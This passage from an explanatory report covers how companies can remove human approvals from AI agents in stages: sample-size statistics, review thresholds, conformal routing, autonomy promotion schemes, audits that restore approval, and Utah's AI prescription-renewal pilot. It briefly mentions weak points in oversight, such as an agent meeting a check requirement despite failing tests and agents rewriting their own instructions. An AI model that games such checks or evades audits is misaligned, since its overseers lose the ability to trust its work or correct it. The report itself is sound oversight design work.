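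Zhao wants each claim to specify the users, the unit of work, the failures it covers, the version and the level of confidence. In an invented example, a company will accept a support chatbot only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. The failure rate in tests was 1.8%, but the upper limit of the estimate is 2.9%. The chatbot may well be good enough, but the test was too small to show it, so the company should not accept the chatbot yet.

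Zhao's proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has tested the whole procedure. Zhao also leaves agents mostly for later work, because their failure rates depend on tools, permissions and people as well as on what users ask. But the central point is hard to dispute because it follows from the definition of reliability that engineers already use.

Making a separate claim for each group takes more data, however. The shop gets only 5,000 requests about clothes a month, so it would need six months without a mistake to show that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them. Since the agent actually gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, it would almost certainly fail the test within the first month. The shop could let the agent settle requests about kitchen goods and have its clerks review the 5,000 about clothes, which would cost $10,000 a month.

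## Removing approvals in stages and restoring them

Even an agent that has passed all its tests can go wrong in ways that appear only when real payments go out and nobody approves them first. A staged release removes approvals from a few cases at a time, so that the company finds these problems while they affect few customers. The hypothetical refund shop could use this sequence for one operation:

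| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it (invented) | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The agent has passed its tests in the staging copy | Cases on which the agent and a clerk disagree | Customers' replies to the agent, and errors that the clerk makes too |
| Drafts for approval | 30,000 shadow decisions with no severe error and no unexplained disagreement | Mistakes that clerks correct, and faults in the live tools | Mistakes that clerks approve, and how the agent copes with no clerk to ask |
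| Unattended on 1% of requests, all low-risk | Automatic checks catch enough planted errors to replace the clerks | Gross faults, such as paying twice | Rare errors, and anything peculiar to riskier requests |
| Wider release with sampled audits | A clean record at the previous size | Gradual decline, and errors too rare to appear in the 1% release | Most individual errors, and nearly all severe ones |
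| Return to approval | An alarm, a severe error or an untested change | The cause of the fault, because clerks see every new case | Errors the agent made before the alarm |

In shadow mode, the harness runs the agent on real requests but discards any call that would change something. A clerk decides each case without seeing the agent's answer. The agent has to run before the clerk issues a refund, or it will find the refund already on record.

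Shadow mode is the cheapest source of evidence about rare errors because it can cover every request while clerks do their usual work. Nine days provide 30,000 comparisons. If the agent and the clerks disagree on 2% of them, a second clerk can settle the 600 disputed cases for $1,200. The comparison can't reveal a doctored photo that fools both the agent and the clerk. If the agent asks a question that the clerk didn't, no customer answers it, so the comparison also can't show what would have happened next.

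### What a 1% release can show

At 100,000 requests a month, a 1% release covers 1,000 requests a month. The rule of three requires 30,000 error-free requests to support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 10,000, so the release would have to run for 30 months. A single error would extend that to 47 months.

One clean month rules out only error rates above about 1 in 333, which is 30 times the target. An agent that gets 1% of requests wrong would make about ten errors in that month and almost certainly be detected, but one that gets 1 in 1,000 wrong could easily have a clean month. A small release is therefore good for catching a missing permission or a payment tool that pays twice, but it can't show that the agent is 99.99% reliable.

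The shop can collect evidence faster by enlarging the release as the record grows. In this invented schedule, clerks check every unattended case afterwards and find no errors:

| Month | Share unattended | Clean requests before the month starts | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors that rate would cause in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 15 |
| 3 | 25% | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 13 |
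| 4 | 100% | 31,000 | 1 in 10,333 | 10 |

Each month's release is about four or five times as large as the last, which keeps the plausible number of errors roughly level. Jumping from 1% to 100% after one month would risk about 300 wrong payouts. The checks cost $62,000 over the first three months. If clerks notice only 70% of errors, the figures in the last column rise by nearly half.

The schedule also assumes that every month brings the same kinds of request. If the first 1,000 requests are all claims for kitchen goods under $50, their record supports releasing more such claims, but not claims for clothes. The shop should start each new kind of claim at a small share.

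### When a case should go to a person

During a wide release, clerks still see some cases, and the shop has to choose which. Let p be the probability that the agent is wrong, r the share of errors that reviewers catch, L the loss from an error and c the cost of a review. A review prevents a loss only if the agent is wrong and the reviewer notices, so it pays when

c < p × r × L

or, equivalently, when p is above c/(r × L). With a $2 review, a 70% catch rate and a $50 loss, the threshold is 5.7%. (The earlier figure of 4% assumed that clerks catch everything.) If the loss is $5,000, perhaps because fraudsters could reuse the same trick a hundred times, the threshold falls to 0.057%, or about 1 in 1,750.

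By this rule, the shop shouldn't review ordinary refunds at all, because if the agent gets 1% of them wrong, a $2 review saves only 35 cents on average. The managers' target of 1 in 10,000 is much stricter than the rule, so they evidently think a wrong payout costs more than the $50 in the accounts. Reviewing a case with a 1% chance of error makes sense only if a mistake costs at least $286. Managers who believe a mistake costs that much should use that figure in the formula, so that clerks and engineers apply the same standard.

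Sending clerks more cases can lower their catch rate, which makes each review less worthwhile. At the 13.6% catch rate that testers achieved on Claude Code's permission prompts, the threshold for a $50 loss would be 29%.

### Confidence thresholds

To apply the formula case by case, the harness needs an estimate of p for each request. Under Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow developed in his work on character recognition in the 1950s, a machine gives its most probable answer unless the chance of that answer being wrong exceeds the cost of handing the case over divided by the cost of an error. With imperfect reviewers, the refund agent would settle a case alone if its confidence was at least 94.3%, and otherwise pass it to a clerk.

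Chow's rule works only if the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. In the Princeton tests, leading models were overconfident on customer-service tasks. If an agent reports 95% confidence in a group of cases but is right on only 85% of them, the rule will let it settle cases that a clerk should see.

Conformal methods avoid this problem by setting the threshold from the agent's past results, without assuming that its percentages are accurate. One version, conformal risk control, works as follows:

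1. The shop collects past cases with known answers and records the agent's confidence in each.
2. For each possible threshold, it counts the cases that the agent would have accepted and got wrong.
3. It adds one to that count, in case the next request is also wrong, and divides by the number of cases plus one.
4. It uses the lowest threshold at which the result is within the chosen limit.

With 20,000 past cases, a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows 19 wrong acceptances, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows one. With fewer than 9,999 cases, no threshold can satisfy the stricter limit, so every request goes to a clerk.

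*CRC-Router* (2026) uses this method in medical AI to decide, for each finding, whether to accept a model's prediction or escalate it. It limits the probability that a prediction is both accepted and wrong. The limit applies to all cases, including escalated ones, so if the refund agent settled half of its requests without escalating them, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would permit an error rate of 1 in 5,000 among those it settled. *CORA* (2026) applies the same approach to agents that operate a phone, keeping the rate of harmful actions within a limit the user sets.

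The guarantee assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, as if they had all been shuffled together. A sale, a new kind of fraud or a new model breaks this assumption. *CORA* notes that sequences of actions add difficulties, because each step depends on earlier ones and conditions change over time. The shop also needs correct answers for the cases it uses to set the threshold. Once the agent works alone, clerks see only the escalated cases, so the shop has to audit a random sample of the accepted ones to keep the threshold current.

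Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average result over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and a particular threshold can turn out worse. This weaker guarantee needs only 9,999 cases, while the rule of three requires 30,000 for 95% confidence. The method also doesn't cap the clerks' workload. If the agent is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers, a strict limit will send nearly everything to a person.

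### Three schemes for promotion and demotion

Several proposals from 2026 turn such evidence into rules for raising and lowering an agent's autonomy.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent a separate autonomy level for each skill. The agent starts by observing, then produces drafts in isolation, then produces drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally works alone. After the first step, each promotion requires a person's recorded authorisation and a correction rate that is both below a fixed limit and lower than it was three evaluation windows earlier. If the company has a validated automatic scorer, enough of the outputs must also pass it. Demotion happens automatically when corrections become too frequent or the inputs too unfamiliar.

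In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) propose five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent earns a level for one class of task by meeting that level's requirements on a set of reference tasks. It loses the level if its results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade.

Shajari ties an agent's authority to the evidence that currently supports it, up to a ceiling the owner sets. Authority can shrink even when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the shop tested its refund agent with current courier records. If the courier's feed then stops updating, those tests no longer apply, and the harness would require approval until the feed recovers.

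| Scheme | What its researchers tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | The quality of answers to 40 to 60 prompts in each arm of a pilot | The promotion and demotion rules |
| Khan and Kumar K S | Logging and measurement of 45 sessions by one developer | The levels and their requirements |
| Shajari | Reducing and restoring authority in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker | Use outside that setting |

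None of these tests comes close to supporting an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Weber and Taneja give no figures for the size of a window or for the limits. An error-free window of 60 outputs, the most they used in any arm of the pilot, would rule out only error rates above 5%. A window would need 30,000 outputs to support the refund shop's target. Comparing that window with the one three windows earlier would take 120,000 requests, or 36 days of full volume, and $240,000 in reviews.

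Requiring improvement is also a poor test. An agent whose correction rate isn't changing would pass almost half the time by chance, while an agent with no corrections in either window would fail, because zero is not lower than zero. Requiring only that the correction rate stay below the limit would make more sense. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped checking, and they recommend periodically planting errors to find out. Hardly anyone corrects the agent after the last promotion, so automatic demotion then depends on audits or on the scorer.

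Their pilot does support one part of the scheme, that monitoring can detect a decline in measured quality and help repair it. When requests moved to a new topic, the average quality score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and the score for giving a practical next step fell to 0.770. Switching to another way of generating answers restored the average. A language model did the scoring, on one collection of material and without margins of error, so the pilot doesn't show that the agent deserved more autonomy.

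Khan and Kumar K S measured whether anyone or anything had checked the agent's work. They estimate that 23% of episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the completion. Their fourth level, for agents that build on one another's work, would require proof for at least 95% of completed items. In these sessions, 42% had it.

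The prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so an agent could meet the requirement with failing tests. Even if all 322 items had been proved correct, they would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 107. One developer working at that pace would need several decades to complete 30,000 items, so a company would have to pool results from many developers or generate test tasks in bulk.

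### Monitoring and the return to approval

Once the refund agent runs unattended, the shop depends on audits to notice a decline. Suppose clerks audit a random 5% of cases, at a cost of $10,000 a month, and recognise 70% of the errors they see, so that they find about one error in 29. If the agent makes ten errors a month, the clerks will find at least one of them in roughly three months out of ten. A single finding is therefore a reason to investigate but not to restore approvals.

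The shop could instead restore approvals after three findings within 30 days. An agent that just meets its target would trigger this rule in about one month in 180. One that got ten times worse would trigger it in its first month about two-thirds of the time, and one that got a hundred times worse would usually trigger it within three days.

Whatever the error rate, an average of about 86 wrong payouts go through before clerks find the third one. Those payouts would cost the shop $4,300. Auditing 20% of cases would reduce the number of wrong payouts to about 21, but the audits would cost $40,000 a month. The shop should restore approvals immediately after a single severe error.

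Alarms based on counts can be misleading when failures cluster. Pan, Hong and Xie found that Waymo's monthly disengagements varied about twice as much as independent events would. The company's disengagement rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but once the researchers allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. At the refund shop, three errors in a week may all come from one outdated courier record. The shop should still restore approvals first and look for the common cause afterwards.

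Pan, Hong and Xie recommend matching the response to the risk, from extra logging, to pausing the agent and asking a person to confirm, to isolating the system. For incidents, they adapt a long-established engineering procedure called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). The shop records each failure with the agent's version, the tool calls, the permissions checked and anything a person did. It then finds the cause, corrects it and compares failure rates before and after the correction.

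Weber and Taneja distinguish an agent that has got worse from people whose standards have changed and from scoring criteria that have shifted, any of which can raise the measured error rate. If clerks have started refusing claims without a receipt and nobody has updated the specification, audits will show a sudden rise in errors although the agent behaves as before. The remedy in that case is to settle the policy rather than replace the model.

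Restoring approvals also takes people. Reviewing every request would take about 42 full-time clerks, but a shop that reviews only 5% as escalations and 5% as audits needs about four. If those four had to approve everything, the backlog would grow by about 3,000 cases a day, and hurried clerks would miss more errors. The shop can restore approvals for one kind of claim at a time, hold payments in the queue while it investigates, or arrange for temporary staff in advance. It should also rehearse the switch, because an automatic return to approval works only if someone is available to approve.

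Finally, clerks have to recheck the cases the agent settled before the alarm. They can search the logs for cases with the same fault, such as payments that relied on the outdated courier record, instead of rereading the whole month's.

### Requalifying a changed agent

A new model, prompt or tool can invalidate old evidence, but the shop doesn't always have to collect all of it again. It can run the old and new versions on the same 30,000 archived cases in its staging copy. If the two versions' decisions differ on 1% of the cases, clerks need to read only those 300, which costs $600 instead of $60,000. On yes-or-no decisions, the new version's error rate on the archive is at most the old version's rate plus the share of cases where they differ and the new one is wrong.

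The comparison inherits the weaknesses of the archive, which contains no new frauds and no replies to questions that the old version never asked. A changed agent therefore still needs a live stage, and a larger change needs an earlier one:

| Change (all rules invented) | Retest | Stage to restart from |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in a fixed email template | A clerk reads the template | None |
| New sentence in the prompt | Replay of archived cases | Unattended on 1% |
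| New model | Replay of archived cases, then nine days beside the clerks | Shadow mode |
| Changed payment tool | Trial payments in the provider's test environment | Drafts for approval |

The shop should keep the old version ready until the new one has qualified. If the provider retires the old model before then, the shop can fall back only on its clerks.

Some agents also change themselves by saving lessons or rewriting their own instructions. Pan, Hong and Xie would treat each saved change as a new version that needs testing. Shajari argues that an agent shouldn't automatically keep its earlier authority after such a change. For a refund agent with a strict target, the simplest policy is to switch off this learning in live use and release the lessons as an ordinary update.

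### Doctors' approvals in Utah

The clearest documented case of removing approvals is Claude Code's auto mode, described earlier, which blocked far more of the dangerous test commands than people did. The most detailed public record of removing approvals in stages comes from medicine. Since January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has handled Utah residents' requests to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines, at $4 per renewal.

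Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of doctor review for AI prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision after the prescription is sent. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The plan excludes controlled substances, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. It names measures such as the rate at which doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds.

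Accounts differ on how the first phase counts cases. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes 250 reviews for each class of drug rather than 250 patients in all. The difference is large because the agreement sorts its medicines into nine classes. Counting by class is safer because a good record with allergy tablets is little evidence of reliability with blood thinners.

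The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately, arguing that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor reviewing every refill. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that this was still the case in July and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

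Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports results that Doctronic gave the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. From January to September, the service received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Doctronic says that its AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that no patient was harmed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the figures for the state.

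If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, serious disagreements occurred in more than 2% of them. That is a reason to keep doctors reviewing renewals, although a disagreement isn't always the AI's mistake. If each drug class needs 250 completed renewals, at most two of the nine classes can have finished the first phase. These accounts don't establish that any prescription has gone out without a doctor reviewing it first, so the results describe supervised operation.

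The pilot also shows a limit of escalation rules, which "cannot escalate on data the system does not see," according to researchers quoted in Nonalgorithmic. Some of the listed medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use, but the researchers found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results.

A sister pilot, run by the company Legion, does have pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, after which checks move to monthly random samples. The first mark allows up to four disagreements, so a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about 13% of the time. A system that just passed the second mark, with nine disagreements, could have a true rate of up to about 1.6%.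 Even perfect agreement on all 1,000 would rule out only rates above 0.3%. These stages can therefore expose a seriously faulty system, but they can't show that errors are as rare as 1 in 1,000.

### Where the law requires a person

The law requires some approvals however good the evidence is. Perrone reports that US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah could run its pilots only because the state can waive some of its own rules for companies testing new technology. Doctronic's waiver from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lasts 12 months from signing, and either side can end it at any time. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

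Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. Where the regulation allows these decisions, people can usually demand that a human reconsider. Refusing a $40 refund probably isn't serious enough for the restriction to apply.

The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance. As Khan and Kumar K S summarise it, Article 14 requires effective human oversight, which includes understanding the system's outputs and being able to decide not to use them. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so sampled audits and a working off-switch may satisfy part of it. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November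 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these, so a company needs to check which date now applies to its system.
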